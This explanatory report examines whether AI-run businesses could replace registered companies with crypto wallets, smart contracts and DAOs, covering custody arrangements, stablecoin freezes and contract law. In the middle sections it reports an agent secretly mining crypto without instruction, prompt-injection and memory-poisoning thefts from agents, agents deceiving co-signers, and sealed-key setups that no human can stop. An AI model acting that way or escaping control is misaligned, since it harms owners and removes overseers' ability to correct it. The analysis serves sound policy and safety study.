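# Crypto wallets and decentralized autonomous organizations as alternatives to registered companies for AI-run organizations

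## Registered companies, blockchains and the needs of an AI-run organization

A company register is a public list of the companies that exist under a state's law, with some information about each. Someone creates a company by filing a document with the registrar, and the company can then own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. Public blockchains offer something superficially similar to company registration. Anyone can open an account on one without filing anything, hold assets there, and set up programs that pay out under fixed conditions.

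The resemblance raises the question of whether an AI-run organization needs to be a registered company at all. In an AI-run organization, AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, whether or not humans own it or could overrule them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and payment services. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that such an organization would not need a registered company. Agents have no legal status, so they cannot open bank accounts or enter binding agreements without a human or a company to sponsor them, but using a public blockchain requires no identity document. For agreements between agents, Xu proposes blockchain programs that would serve as contract, escrow agent and court. If Xu is right, a business of some size could operate without appearing in any register, and people who consult registers to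 learn whom they are dealing with would not find it there.

At least one early AI-run business relied on a registered company. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave in real commerce, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, but their formal employer is Andon Labs, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. The company's two founders signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The case shows which jobs the company and its founders took on when the agent took over the decisions. It doesn't prove that an AI-run shop must have a company behind it, because Andon Labs chose this arrangement partly to protect the staff.

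### The example firm

The test case is a hypothetical firm that sells data analysis. AI agents find the customers, do the work, send the invoices and choose the suppliers. The firm earns 50,000 dollars a month, with 20,000 (40%) coming from customers who pay only by bank transfer to a company and 30,000 from customers with no such rule. It spends 30,000 a month on computing and 8,000 on human contractors, which leaves 12,000. It also wants to lease a server room.

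To carry on this business the firm must be able to do six things.

| Need | In the example firm | What the other side wants |
|---|---|---|
| Receive money | 50,000 dollars a month | For 20,000 of it, a bank account in a company's name |
| Hold money | A surplus of 12,000 a month | Creditors want assets they can reach if the firm defaults |
| Buy computing | 30,000 a month | Payment, and a customer who answers for misuse |
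| Hire people | Contractors at 8,000 a month | Somebody who owes them their fees |
| Lease premises | A server room | A tenant who will still exist, and can still pay, in year three |
| Enforce a debt | Customers who take the analysis and don't pay | A claimant whom a court will recognize |

Without the bank-transfer customers, who provide 40% of revenue, the firm would take in 30,000 dollars a month against costs of 38,000. It would lose 8,000 dollars a month unless it could cut its computing and contractor bills along with the lost work. Receiving, holding and spending money depend mostly on control over an asset, but hiring, leasing and collecting debts depend on promises that somebody may later have to enforce. Promises made by or to a party that the law does not recognize are harder to enforce.

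### What registration gives the organization

In Delaware, for example, where many large American companies are incorporated, a person or an existing organization creates a corporation by filing a certificate with the state under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. The corporation then has legal personality, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The powers listed in the Code cover nearly everything in the table, including buying and leasing property, appointing and paying agents, borrowing, and taking part in any court proceeding.

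A corporation also exists indefinitely unless its certificate sets an end date. If the example firm were a corporation, its server-room lease would survive the death of a founder, a sale of the shares, or the replacement of one AI model by another, because the tenant would still be the same.

Limited liability is the best-known benefit of registering a company. By default, the stockholders of a Delaware corporation do not owe its debts, except where their own conduct makes them liable. If the corporation owed its landlord $200,000 and had only $50,000, the landlord could not collect the other $150,000 from the stockholders merely because they owned shares.

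Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argued in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that limited liability is of secondary importance. In their account, a firm is the common party to many contracts, so it needs someone with authority to commit it and a pool of assets to back its promises. A person trading alone already has both. Organizational law adds a pool of assets that belongs to the firm, which the firm's creditors can claim before the personal creditors of its owners and managers. They call this affirmative asset partitioning. Limited liability, which they call defensive asset partitioning, protects the owners' assets from the firm's creditors.

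Suppose three human investors own the example firm in equal shares and one of them goes bankrupt. If the firm is a corporation, the bankrupt investor's creditors can take that investor's third of the shares. They cannot force the firm to sell its servers, because liquidation generally requires the agreement of at least a majority of the shareholders. If the firm is instead a partnership that any partner may end at will, Hansmann and Kraakman note that those creditors can generally force a liquidation, although the partnership's own creditors still have first claim on its assets. A landlord deciding whether to sign a five-year lease with the firm therefore has good reason to care about its legal form.

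Hansmann and Kraakman think it generally infeasible for the investors to get the same result by private agreement. A contract binds only the people who sign it, so each investor would have to persuade every personal lender, present and future, to be repaid only after the firm's creditors, and the landlord would have to trust that nobody had missed one. *Organizational Law As Commitment Device* (Ricks, 2016) describes asset partitioning as the dominant view among business law scholars. It is also the function most easily overlooked in comparisons with blockchains. A program can make assets very hard to seize, but that alone gives nobody a legally ranked claim on them.

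### What registration gives outsiders

Getting these benefits requires some disclosure, and how much depends heavily on the state. A Delaware certificate of incorporation must include the corporation's name, which has to differ from the other names on the state's records, details of its share classes, and the name and address of the person who files it (the incorporator). It can state the purpose simply as any lawful activity. It need not name the shareholders, and it must name the first directors only if the incorporator's powers end at filing.

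It must, however, name a registered agent, a person or firm in Delaware that accepts court papers for the corporation. (This is unrelated to AI agents.) Under the Delaware Code, a registered agent cannot rely solely on a virtual office or a mail-forwarding service; somebody has to be at a physical address often enough to accept deliveries. The corporation must also give its registered agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact. The registered agent is very useful to creditors because a plaintiff can serve a corporation by delivering the papers to its agent. A lawsuit against an AI-run corporation could therefore begin even if nobody at the business ever answered a message.

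Britain requires far more. Companies House, the registry for UK limited companies, describes openness as something a company gives in return for limited liability. Anyone can search its register online for free and find a company's official address and accounts, its directors' names and nationalities, and most details of the people with significant control over it. Directors and controllers must verify their identities. Their home addresses and full dates of birth stay off the public register, though the police and credit reference agencies can obtain them in some circumstances.

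For a few years the United States was moving toward a partial equivalent. The Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that permanently exempts US companies and US persons, and a plan to delete what US persons had already reported. The rule took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026). Foreign companies that fall under the Act must still report their foreign owners.

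So a Delaware corporation can comply fully with the law without its certificate or FinCEN's database naming a human who owns it. If the example firm stayed unregistered in Britain, outsiders would lack a substantial record of who controls it, whereas in Delaware they would mostly lack a name and an address for serving a lawsuit. Neither Britain nor Delaware requires a company to disclose whether humans or AI agents make its daily decisions.

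### Keys, wallets and programs

Assets on a blockchain are controlled with a private key, a secret number that authorizes transfers. Software uses the private key to derive a public key and an address, the public identifier to which the ledger assigns assets. The US standards agency NIST (2026) defines a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses, displays balances and signs transactions; a smart contract can also serve as one. The assets themselves are entries on the ledger and are not stored in the wallet.

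To pay somebody, the owner of a key signs a transaction, a message that describes a change to the ledger. Computers in the network check the signature, agree on the order of transactions and add them to the ledger in blocks. A recorded payment is difficult to reverse, and the payer has no bank to contact for help.

This process does not require a name. One user can generate any number of keys, and the signature check links a transaction to whoever holds the key, but not to a real-world identity, according to OpenGov Asia's summary of an earlier NIST report. NIST notes that on most public blockchains, anyone can inspect the transactions, while the identities behind them remain pseudonymous. A public blockchain by itself therefore gives a detailed history of payments without names, almost the reverse of a company register, which gives names and little detail about money.

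Some blockchains also store programs called smart contracts, which hold assets and move them by fixed rules. A smart contract runs only when a transaction triggers it, and it can use data from outside the blockchain only if a service called an oracle supplies it. Smart contracts often track the balances of tokens, which are units of value or rights on the ledger. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts and usually makes decisions by token vote.

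The example firm's costs are in dollars, so it would have little use for a currency that might lose a tenth of its value between invoice and payday. It would more likely accept stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers try to keep each one worth a dollar, usually by holding reserves and promising to redeem the tokens for ordinary money. The issuer is usually a company, so a firm that had avoided registering as a company would still depend on one to redeem its savings.

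Somebody also eventually has to exchange tokens for bank money, or the reverse. Exchanges and other services that do this are called on-ramps and off-ramps, and anti-money-laundering law in most major economies requires them to check their customers' identities. An individual typically shows an identity document, while a business typically shows its registration papers and names the people who own or control it. An AI agent that has only a key can do neither, so it must find a human or a company to open the account, or avoid regulated exchanges. The checks also let an exchange connect a customer's name to the addresses that the customer uses.

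### Two ways of keeping accounts

Blockchains differ in how they record who has what, and the two largest, Bitcoin and Ethereum, do it in quite different ways.

Bitcoin's ledger records outputs rather than balances. Each output is an amount that a particular address can spend. A payment spends one or more unspent outputs in full and creates new ones. Say the example firm has received 0.5 bitcoin at address A and 0.3 at address B, and owes a contractor 0.6. Neither output is large enough, so the firm's wallet builds a transaction that spends both, signing for each with the matching key. The transaction creates an output of 0.6 at the contractor's address and sends the change, 0.1999, to a new address, C, which the firm also controls. The remaining 0.0001 is the fee. The balance a wallet displays is the sum of the unspent outputs that its keys can unlock.

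Ethereum works more like a bank's ledger. Each address has an account with a balance, and a payment lowers one balance and raises another. If the firm holds 0.8 ether at address E and pays a contractor 0.6, its balance falls by the payment and the fee, and the rest stays at E.

| | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's funds before | 0.5 at A and 0.3 at B | 0.8 at E |
| Keys that sign | Those for A and B | That for E |
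| The contractor receives | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fee | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The firm's funds after | 0.1999 at C | 0.1999 at E |

A stablecoin payment on Ethereum works the same way, except that the stablecoin's smart contract keeps its own table of addresses and amounts. The firm sends a transaction to the smart contract, which subtracts 600 dollars' worth of tokens from the firm's entry and adds them to the contractor's. The firm ordinarily pays the fee in ether, so it needs a little ether as well.

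The two systems feel much the same to the firm but look different to someone reading the ledger. The Bitcoin payment used A and B together in one transaction, which suggests that one party held both keys, and it left change at C, which probably belongs to that party too. Address clustering, the grouping of addresses that appear to be under common control, began with traces of this kind. The Ethereum payment reveals no second address belonging to the firm, but E stays in use, so the firm's income, computing bills and contractor payments can accumulate in a single public history. If the firm had split its ether between two addresses, with too little in either to cover the contractor's fee, it would have had to pay in two parts or first move ether from one address to the other, and either would leave a different kind of trace.

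## Holding assets by cryptographic key

A blockchain shows which address can spend an asset, but not who is entitled to it. Control is the ability to move an asset, while ownership is a right to it that courts protect. If a thief copies the example firm's private key and sends its bitcoin to another address, the thief can spend the coins and the firm can't, even though the thief has no right to them. If a developer dies without passing on a key, the heirs inherit the coins but can't move them.

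The law sometimes favors the person who controls an asset over its owner. The Transactional Lawyer (2022), a commercial-law newsletter, explains that a thief acquires no property rights in stolen cash but can pass good title to the next person. Without that rule, a shop would have to investigate the history of every banknote. Similar rules now cover crypto in much of the United States. They matter for AI-run organizations because an AI agent can control a wallet but cannot own anything.

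### Four ways to hold the key

The agent's control over the assets depends on where its developer puts the private key. Suppose the example firm has saved its monthly surplus of $12,000 for a year and holds the resulting $144,000 in crypto. In all four arrangements below, whoever runs the agent's servers can switch the agent off.

| Arrangement | Who can move the funds | Who else can stop the agent spending | Whom a court could order to act |
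|---|---|---|---|
| A provider runs the wallet | The provider, normally on the agent's instructions | The provider | The provider or the account holder |
| The agent has the key and the developer keeps a copy | Either of them, alone | The developer, by moving the money first | The developer |
| Two of three keys must sign (agent, developer, outside custodian) | Any two of the three | The developer and the custodian, if both refuse to sign | The developer and the custodian, who can pay without the agent |
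| The key is sealed in hardware | Only the agent's program | Nobody, unless the program allows it | The server's operator, but only to switch the agent off |

With a custodial (provider-run) wallet, the agent never has the key. It sends a request to the provider, which checks it against the account's rules and signs if it complies. A court order to the provider therefore works much like an order to a bank. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists custodial wallets among the few places where somebody can impose controls on crypto, which is why regulators often require identity checks there.

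When the developer keeps a copy of the agent's key, either of them can sign payments, and the ledger doesn't show which of them made a disputed payment. If both try to spend the same coins, the network accepts only one of the payments. The developer can empty the wallet in an emergency, but so can anyone who steals either copy of the key. A court could order the developer to hand over the 144,000 dollars if the plaintiff can identify the developer.

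A multisignature wallet moves funds only when a set number of keys sign. If two of three keys are required, the agent can prepare a payment but needs the developer or the custodian to approve it. The developer and the custodian can also pay without the agent, so the money remains accessible if the agent is lost or misbehaves. If the firm instead required signatures from both the agent and the developer, the developer could veto any payment, but losing either key would make all the funds inaccessible. Marino and Juels suggest human co-signers as a safeguard for agents with crypto. They also want research into how agents might deceive people into approving payments without checking them, which seems a real danger when a co-signer has to approve forty payments a day.

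The last arrangement uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that, by design, the machine's operator cannot read or change. The agent's program generates its key there, and the key never leaves. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the key or sign in the agent's place. A court could order the developer to pay a creditor, but the developer could not obey unless the program accepted outside instructions. Switching off the machine would stop the agent and leave the 144,000 dollars at an address nobody could spend from.

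The seal has weaknesses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026; edited by Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels), a survey from the research group IC3, points out that users must trust that the maker built the system as promised and kept no copy of the private key. The hardware may also be open to attack. Even without breaking the seal, an operator can interrupt the program and restore an earlier state, erasing whatever the agent has stored in memory since then.

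### Property and a holder that is not a person

In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, the lawyer Hoppe (2026) explains that AI systems have no legal personality in US law, so they can manage assets but cannot own them, and the law has to attribute their actions to a human or a company. Statutes on digital assets have not changed this, though they have made the legal position of human and corporate holders much clearer.

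The main American text is Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model code that each state enacts for itself. Its drafters added the article in 2022 to cover "controllable electronic records", a category that plausibly includes bitcoin, ether and stablecoins, according to Croke Fairchild's *Control Is the New Possession* (2026). New York's version took effect in June 2026. More than 30 other jurisdictions, including Delaware, had already adopted the amendments in some form, according to Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026).

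The New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* sets out the current test. A person has control of an electronic record if the system gives them the power to enjoy substantially all of the record's benefit, and the exclusive power to prevent others from doing so and to transfer control. The person must also be able to readily show that they have these powers, but they can do this with a cryptographic key, without giving a name.

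"Exclusive" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary speech. Two founders with identical copies of a key can both have control, because the Code allows people to share the power. But a founder who needs a colleague's signature to act does not have control if the colleague can act alone.

Only a person can pass this test. The definition of "person" in the New York State Senate's *General Definitions* includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and "any other legal or commercial entity". It does not mention software, and the catch-all is unlikely to cover an AI agent that has no legal personality. However, partnerships and associations can exist without a filing, so the people behind an unregistered business may qualify as a group.

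When a key is sealed in hardware, only the agent can move the money, and the agent is not a person. It is therefore doubtful that anybody has control under the wording of Article 12.

Control of an asset does not settle who owns it. Under the New York State Senate's *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible*, other law generally decides who acquires a right in the asset. The important exception, which resembles the old rule for cash, protects a buyer who pays for the asset and obtains control of it in good faith and without notice of anyone else's property claim. That buyer takes the asset free of such claims. If a thief sold the firm's bitcoin to such a buyer, the firm's owners could sue the thief but could not recover the coins from the buyer.

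Article 12 and related changes also give lenders a legally ranked claim on crypto. Croke Fairchild explains that a lender who takes control of a borrower's crypto outranks one who only filed a public notice of a claim, even if the notice came first. But only a borrower with legal personality can grant the claim, and nobody can give a lender control of a sealed key. Courts in states that have not adopted the amendments might apply the older rules, which include neither this priority nor the protection for good-faith buyers.

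A court deciding who owns the example firm's 144,000 dollars would look for a human or a company behind the agent, most plausibly whoever deployed it and receives the profit. If one developer runs the firm without registering anything, the money is probably the developer's own. The developer's personal creditors could then claim it alongside the firm's landlord, which asset partitioning would prevent. Ownership is harder to determine when an agent acquires something without being asked to. Marino and Juels mention an agent at Alibaba that opened hidden network connections to mine crypto without any human instruction.

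English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, which are physical objects, and things in action, which are rights such as debts. The Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that crypto tokens fit neither category well and recommended legislation to confirm a third, according to its *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*. The single operative sentence of the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* allows a thing to be property even if it fits neither category. The Act came into force on December 2, 2025, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

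The Act does not specify which assets belong in the further category, as a speaker told Parliament in the debates collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 9 contributions to the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*. It also does not change who can own property. It helps people and companies establish that their bitcoin is property, but it gives an AI agent no rights in the bitcoin the agent controls.

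### How issuers freeze stablecoins

An organization that keeps its savings in stablecoins depends on the issuer as well as on the key. The largest issuers, including Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC), can blacklist an address through their token's smart contract, which then blocks transfers from that address even if the signature is valid. Blacklisting works against all four key arrangements, including the sealed key.

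Tether can also destroy frozen tokens. Circle has no mechanism for destroying tokens and reissuing them elsewhere, so its frozen funds stay where they are until it receives formal legal approval to release them, according to *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* by the compliance company AMLBot. Circle acts only in response to court orders and sanctions, whereas Tether works proactively with police and blockchain-analysis firms. AMLBot links this difference to the gap in its figures for 2023 to 2025, which show that Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses and Circle froze $109 million at 372.

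Tether's freezes have since become more frequent. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether froze more than $2.24 billion across 4,858 addresses in the 12 months to mid-2026. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) reports that it froze $344 million at two addresses in April 2026, in coordination with US law enforcement and the Treasury's sanctions office. Tether has removed only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses from its list, according to EMM Legal. It later destroyed about $698 million of the tokens it froze in 2025, more than half of that year's total, according to Unlock Blockchain.

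The US Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025) will require US-licensed issuers of payment stablecoins to have the technology to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze, burn or block the coins, and to comply with those orders. The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first, according to Paul, Weiss' *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*.

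Steptoe's *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance* points out that the duty to freeze extends to tokens in wallets that people run for themselves, even if those people have never dealt with the issuer. The Act exempts transactions through wallets that support "an individual's own custody" only from its limits on issuing and selling stablecoins.

Holding foreign stablecoins is not an easy way to avoid these orders, because exchanges and similar businesses are barred from offering them in the United States unless the issuer can and will comply. O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* that the Treasury has proposed rules to implement this requirement and is considering whether platforms should check the seize, freeze and burn functions in a token's code.

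A lawful order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, but the definition doesn't require the owner's name. An address might therefore be enough, which would make freezing unusually effective against an organization that no register lists. Freezing is less useful to the example firm's landlord, because a freeze alone doesn't get the rent paid. An ordinary state-court judgment for unpaid rent also may not qualify as a lawful order, which must be issued under federal law.

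An agent willing to accept price swings could also move its savings into bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them, before anyone obtained a freezing order. Marino and Juels observe that money launderers still use stablecoins heavily even though they can be frozen, so the controls evidently miss a lot of laundering.

### Agents that have held wallets

Some AI agents have already handled substantial sums. The best known is Truth Terminal, which received a wallet containing a joke token called GOAT. Marino and Juels report that the agent raised the value of the holding to more than $1 million by promoting the token. This is good evidence that an agent can attract money from human buyers. Marino and Juels do not identify who else could use the wallet's key, however, so the case is weak evidence that the agent had sole control of the money.

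Lobstar Wilde, another agent, tried to tip somebody $100 worth of crypto but sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels do not describe its key arrangement either, but evidently no spending cap or attentive co-signer stopped the transfer, and no bank could reverse it. The sender might still have a legal claim, because the recipient of a tip pays nothing for it and so would not get the protection that Article 12 gives to buyers. Whether the claim succeeded would depend on other law, and a human or a company would have to bring it, since the agent cannot sue.

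An attacker took about $100,000 worth of ether from an agent called AIXBT. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to command injection, in which an attacker slips in instructions that a system carries out as if they were legitimate. If they are right, sealing the key in hardware would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to steal it. Allen and colleagues describe research on a similar weakness in agents built with ElizaOS, a popular framework for crypto agents, where false entries in an agent's memory could lead it to make unauthorized payments. A human co-signer or a low spending limit would be a better defense against such attacks, but would slow the agent down.

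The agents on Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, come closest to holding assets without human access. They run in trusted execution environments, have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their computing, and create successor agents. According to Hu and Fangting, some lines of agents survived in the market and others died out. Hu and Long (2026) write in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that no human can intervene to stop such agents. Both papers are mainly speculative design, and they share an author, so neither independently confirms the other.

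Humans still had a good deal of influence over the Spore.fun agents. They supplied the models, chips and computing network, and the agents needed buyers for their tokens. None of these people could sign for an agent's wallet, but an agent that ran out of money would stop until somebody added more.

### What a wallet adds to an agent's autonomy

Allen and colleagues argue that companies selling wallets for AI agents conflate two meanings of "autonomous" when they claim, as they often do, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules ("intelligence autonomy" in the survey's terms). Blockchain developers call a smart contract autonomous if outsiders cannot easily tamper with it, censor it or shut it down ("execution autonomy"). Current AI agents have a lot of intelligence autonomy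 but may have no execution autonomy.

According to the survey, a wallet does not improve the agent's decisions or prevent the people who run its servers from turning them off. It does let the agent pay without waiting for a human to approve each transaction, but banks and card networks can provide that too, and some already do.

The argument fits the cases reasonably well. Lobstar Wilde's wallet let it make a very large payment but did not make the agent harder to switch off. The Spore.fun agents have some execution autonomy, mainly from the sealed hardware and the network that hosts them. Their wallets contribute indirectly, because an agent with money can pay for its own hosting. Hu and Long note that services such as Venice.ai already sell access to AI models for crypto without requiring an account. A wallet can therefore help an agent keep running if someone is willing to sell it computing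 power.

Juels also co-wrote, with Marino, the paper that lists "autonomy" among the new dangers of giving agents crypto. The two positions are compatible because Marino and Juels worry mostly about the payments and smart contracts an agent leaves behind. An operator who switches off a misbehaving agent cannot recall money it has already sent, and a fraudulent smart contract it has deployed can keep taking deposits.

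## What smart contracts can and cannot commit a party to

A legal contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, if necessary by taking assets that the debtor never set aside for the purpose. A smart contract is a program that moves assets already under its control. Businesses can make an ordinary agreement and let a smart contract handle the payments, but a smart contract can also pay out money when nobody has agreed to anything.

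Xu proposes that blockchain programs act as contract, escrow agent and court, so that organizations like the example firm could make and enforce promises without the legal system. The escrow part is the most convincing.

### An escrow, step by step

In an escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Suppose a retailer orders a $10,000 analysis of sales at its 40 shops. The retailer doesn't want to pay before it has the analysis, and the firm doing the work doesn't want to hand it over before the money is safe. A smart contract can hold the money in the meantime.

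1. The firm's agent puts the smart contract on Ethereum. The code fixes the two parties' addresses, the price, a deadline of June 30, and the address of an oracle, the service that will report whether the firm has delivered.
2. The retailer checks the code and deposits $10,000 in stablecoins. From then on, neither side can withdraw the money at will.
3. The firm uploads the analysis to the retailer's server.
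4. The oracle looks at the upload and sends the smart contract a signed message confirming delivery.
5. The smart contract checks that the message came from the oracle's address and pays the firm. If no confirmation arrives by June 30, the retailer can send a transaction that triggers a refund.

A smart contract that holds a retailer's payment in escrow can protect a firm selling it analysis from nonpayment. The firm doesn't have to sue the retailer or even know its name, and the retailer gets its money back if the firm disappears. Neither needs to be a registered company.

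### The outside report

A smart contract's weak point is the oracle, the service that supplies it with outside data. The contract can check who signed a message but not whether the message is true. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. They add that the source's reputation is often a good substitute for that assurance. This seems reasonable for weather or exchange rates, which many people can check, but the quality of a custom data analysis is much harder to verify.

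If the retailer acted as the oracle, it could take the analysis, stay silent and collect the refund, and if the firm did, it could upload an empty file and get paid. The program could check for a file automatically, but a file of the right size and format may still contain a worthless analysis. The parties therefore need a third person to read the work and decide whether it is good enough. That person does much of a judge's job, but the parties usually can't appeal the decision, and either side might offer a bribe. Requiring two out of three reviewers to agree would make bribery more expensive, but it would add two more fees to a $10,000 job.

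Some deals avoid the problem. If two parties swap one token for another on the same blockchain, the program can check both sides of the trade itself, but the example firm makes few deals like that.

### The limit of the deposit

Even with an honest oracle, a smart contract can pay out only what it holds. Suppose a serious error in the analysis leads the retailer to close a profitable shop and lose $80,000. The escrow never held more than $10,000, and it holds nothing once it has paid the firm. A court could award damages, subject to any cap in the parties' agreement, and enforce the award against the defendant's bank account, equipment or future income, none of which the smart contract can reach.

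### Buying data by the call

Many things AI agents buy are too cheap to justify escrow. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, the most widely deployed payment protocol for agents. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that sites had rarely used.

Suppose the example firm buys market data at one cent a call. Its agent sends an ordinary web request to the data provider. The provider's server replies with the 402 code and the payment terms, including the price and the address to pay. The agent signs an authorization to transfer one cent in USDC, Circle's stablecoin, to that address. A relaying service called a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the network fee, so the agent doesn't need any ether. USDC's smart contract checks the signature and moves the cent, and the provider supplies the data.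 The facilitator cannot change the amount or the recipient, because the signature covers both.

The firm needs neither an account with the provider nor a registered company to make this purchase. It would spend $1,000 a month on 100,000 calls. If the provider began returning useless results and the agent noticed after 500 calls, the firm would lose $5 and could switch to a competitor. That loss is too small to sue over, so the lack of an enforceable contract hardly matters. The provider's main reason to behave well is to keep the firm's business.

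The arrangement works less well when bad data causes a larger loss. If the agent did not notice the errors and used the data in the retailer's analysis, the firm might have to refund $10,000 because of calls that cost a few dollars. The x402 payment would prove that the firm had paid the provider, but not what the provider had promised about accuracy.

### Leasing the server room

A lease exposes the landlord to much larger losses over a much longer period. Suppose the landlord wants $4,000 a month for three years and accepts stablecoins. A smart contract could pay the rent every month from a balance that the firm tops up, but the payments would stop if the balance ran out. To guarantee the whole rent, the firm would have to deposit $144,000 upfront, which is everything it saved in a year.

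A deposit of three months' rent, $12,000, is more realistic. If the firm stopped paying after ten months and the landlord took eight months to find another tenant, the landlord would lose $32,000. The deposit would cover $12,000, but to recover the other $20,000 the landlord would need a person or a company to sue. An electrical fire in the server room could cost far more, and the firm could hardly deposit enough to cover every possible accident.

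The firm also depends on the landlord to keep the power and cooling on and let technicians into the building. A smart contract could withhold rent when a sensor reported a power cut, but it could not restore the power, and the sensor would be another oracle that somebody might tamper with. If the landlord sold the building, the firm's right to stay would depend on property law, which lets people and companies hold leases.

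A landlord might still accept an unregistered tenant who paid a large deposit and rented month by month. That arrangement would be more like buying data per call than signing a three-year lease, and either side could end it at short notice.

### How the law treats agreements made by software

A contract can be formed without a human taking part at the moment of agreement. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents of the parties" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what the programs did or the terms they reached. The phrase covers simple ordering software as well as AI agents, but it implies that each program belongs to a party.

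The UN's trade-law commission adopted a more detailed text, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025), and the UN General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Under articles 5 and 6, a court may not reject a contract solely because no human reviewed its formation, because its terms are in computer code, or because they rely on a changing source of outside data. An escrow with an oracle could therefore be part of a valid contract.

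UNCITRAL's Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action was. Otherwise, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected result alone is not a reason to deny that attribution. If the example firm's agent offered the $10,000 analysis for $10, the offer would normally count as the developer's. Article 8, which countries can leave out, would protect the developer if the developer could not reasonably have expected the offer and the retailer knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

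Businesses may eventually get standard clauses on these points. The European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), but the May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not yet approved.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated trades made at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine ran a crypto exchange on which B2C2 traded through a program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of prices from other exchanges, and its ether market was left with almost no orders. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the program had too little market data. The program sold about 309 ether at that price to traders whose positions Quoine's software was automatically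 closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, because Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. The programs were deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and believed up to the time of the trades. They found that the programmer had not known of such a mistake or set the price to exploit one. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

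The majority's approach is difficult to apply to an AI agent built on a language model. B2C2's programmer chose the fallback price, but such an agent may quote a price that nobody chose or even considered. The Model Law explicitly covers non-deterministic systems and focuses on the user instead of the programmer, which seems a better fit. Quoine and B2C2 were also registered companies, so the court could easily decide whom the trades bound.

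### When nobody stands behind the program

If one developer runs the example firm and takes the profit, that developer is very likely the party to its contracts and personally liable for its debts. It is harder to say who owes a customer a refund if the developer sealed the agent's key in hardware, gave up all control and left two years ago, but the agent is still selling analyses.

The customer could argue that the developer still "uses" the system, and the argument would be much stronger if the developer still received the profit. If nobody gives the agent instructions or receives its earnings, article 7 may not identify anyone as the party, and the Model Law doesn't name a substitute. The agent cannot be the party because it has no legal personality. The customer might still be able to sue the developer for negligence or fraud, but would have trouble finding anyone to hold to the contract.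 If the customer refused to pay, the agent would likewise have trouble enforcing the contract.

The closest American authority, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, concerns ordinary code, not AI. Willett (2024) wrote the opinion for a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case involved Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a set of smart contracts that pooled users' crypto to hide where it came from. A user could deposit 100 ether, receive a secret password, and later use it to withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The developers could originally change the pools' code, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, which made the pools immutable.

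The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen crypto. Six users sued. The sanctions statute allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the court had to decide whether Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts were property.

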